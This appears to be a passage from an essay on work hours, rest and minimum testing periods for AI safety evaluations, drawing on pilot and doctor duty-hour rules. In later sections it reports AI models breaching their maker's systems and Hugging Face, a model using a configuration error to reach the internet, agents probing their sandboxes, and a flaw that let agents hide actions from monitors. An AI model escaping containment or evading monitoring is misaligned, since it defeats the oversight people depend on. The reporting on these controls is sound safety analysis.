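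The organisations volunteered for the trial, so they probably expected the four-day week to succeed. Employees also had a reason to report good results, because bad ones might have cost them their extra day off. Average hours fell by only about five a week, less than the full day that "four-day week" implies. A 996 company that dropped two of its six days would still have a 48-hour week, longer than most participants worked before the trial.

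Fan and colleagues asked how people felt but didn't check whether they made better decisions. The improvement in sleep and fatigue gives some reason to expect better decisions, but a trial could test this directly. A company could ask two product teams to find the same hidden fault in a report, one after a month of four-day weeks and the other after a month on the usual schedule.

### Limits set by rule

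Unlike trials, rules also apply to companies that are unwilling to try shorter hours. Doctors in training have had such limits for years. *Resident duty hour modification affects perceptions in medical education* reports weekly limits of 40 to 52.5 hours in Europe and 80 in the United States. The US limit is eight hours more than a 996 week. Canada cut its longest shifts from 32 hours to 26, and Quebec to 16. The evidence on whether these reforms made patients safer is conflicting, as one would expect from the trials.

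Airline pilots have stricter limits. Since 2014, American federal rules have capped a passenger pilot's flight duty at 60 hours in any seven days, and pilots must have 10 hours off before each duty period and 30 consecutive hours off each week. A 996 schedule would satisfy both rest requirements, as it does the European ones, but would exceed the weekly cap by 12 hours.

Pilots must also declare before each flight that they are fit to fly, and the airline may not use one who reports being too tired. People who sleep too little for weeks barely notice how much their performance has declined, so this rule would be a weak safeguard without the cap on hours, which applies however rested pilots feel.

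A cap on hours can also force a schedule to change. When a flight crew reaches its limit, the airline has to find another crew or delay the flight, and no manager can talk a pilot into carrying on. An AI company could similarly bar anyone who has worked more than 60 hours in the past seven days from signing off a safety evaluation. If GPT-4o's testers really worked 20-hour days, they would have reached that limit on the third of the nine days. OpenAI would then have had to bring in more testers, delay the launch or use the older model it had kept in reserve.

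Such a rule needs reliable records. Flights have named crews and departure times, so an airline would struggle to hide that a pilot had worked too long. Salaried engineers rarely record their hours, and a limit achieves little when staff stay late "voluntarily" and the fines are small, as with China's overtime cap. A company could start with the few people who must sign off on a release, since it is easier to keep honest records for ten people than for 5,000.

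### Time off at OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI gave its staff a compulsory week off. Employees often worked up to 80 hours a week, Futurism reported, citing Wired. OpenAI's rival Meta had just hired at least eight of its researchers. Gizmodo described the week off as part of a fight over talent, in which OpenAI had discovered that money could tempt people who came for the mission.

Whatever OpenAI's motive for the week off, people working 80-hour weeks presumably needed the rest. But one week off only lowers their average over the year from 80 hours to 78.5. OpenAI would have had to give its staff 26 weeks off to bring the average down to 40.

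The week off also made managers at OpenAI nervous. One research leader told staff that Meta would use it to press them "to make decisions fast and in isolation". Another told them to refuse job offers with very short deadlines and to talk the choice through first. This is good advice for any important decision made in a hurry and agrees with the research on time pressure, though the managers gave it to people deciding whether to leave the company.

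### Time before a decision

Rest helps people think, but it doesn't give them more time to decide. A team can come back from a week's holiday and still have to launch on Thursday. A company can also postpone a launch while everyone works as hard as before.

In the same summer, OpenAI delayed its first open model in years, although no public accident had forced it to. Sam Altman's reason was that "we need time to run additional safety tests", according to All Global News' *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release*. He also mentioned that the company can't withdraw an open model, since outsiders can download and keep it. This is a good reason to spend more time on an open release than on an update to ChatGPT, but it also makes the delay weak evidence of how OpenAI treats models it can switch off.

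The slowdown at OpenAI in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, was much bigger. An OpenAI employee said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI announced that it would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Altman said that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", Axios reported.

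OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training with rewards) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested safeguards at a smaller scale. Many jobs involving Astra waited until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

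None of this necessarily gave anyone a rest. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had taken substantial engineering work, but didn't mention its staff's hours. The people doing that work may have had their busiest month of the year. A pause in training gives researchers time to look at results, but it also puts security engineers on a deadline, because everyone else is waiting for them to finish.

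One of OpenAI's new procedures sets a default for when there isn't enough time to be sure. If the company's monitoring software detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that the rocket would fail. OpenAI's rule instead makes the people who want to continue prove that it is safe, so a tired engineer doesn't have to win an argument to stop the model.

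The rule reduces rest for the people who provide this protection, since someone has to be awake or reachable all night. If six people share the duty, each is on call more than once a week. Frequent false alarms would interrupt their sleep and lead them to dismiss later alarms, so the company would need either more people on the rota or fewer alarms.

Despite the slowdown, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the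 web uses. Its developers had corrected the underlying fault in February without realising it was a security risk, but had not released a new version.

This is the clearest case of an AI company gaining something from protected time, because the flaws were real and nobody had found them at the usual pace. It doesn't show that rested people would have found them sooner, especially as AI agents did the searching. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, also found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this by late October.

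Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought the August measures were "probably enough" to stop the current generation of agents from causing harm if OpenAI carried them out well, but asked how the company would keep up as models improve. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said "Pacing buys time, not safety" and that a company can't improvise a good slowdown strategy during a crisis. Both comments appear in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

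Minimum testing periods would avoid the improvising, because a company would know the delay before choosing a launch date. miclchen cites the European code of practice and a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, which says that substantially new systems often need at least 20 working days. Both texts allow exceptions, with "most" in the European code and "often" in AEF-1.

A 2026 US government order is weaker still. R&D World reports that the order asks developers to let the government examine certain models for "up to 30 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier version. The arrangement is voluntary and 30 days is the maximum, so a company that allowed three days would arguably comply.

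A minimum testing period also has to specify which version of the model it covers. If testers have 20 working days but receive a changed model on the fifteenth, they have five days with the version the public will use. Restarting the clock after every change would be too strict, because companies fix small faults until the end, and testers would rather see the faults fixed. A reasonable compromise might be to restart it after further training that could change what the model can do.

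The burden of a minimum testing period depends on how often a company releases models. With 20 working days of testing and a new model every ten weeks, testers have six weeks between models to rest and improve their methods. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected a new model every couple of weeks. At that rate, two models would always be in testing at once, and a company would have to hire a second team or give each tester twice the work, much as the hospitals in ROSTERS gave each doctor more patients.
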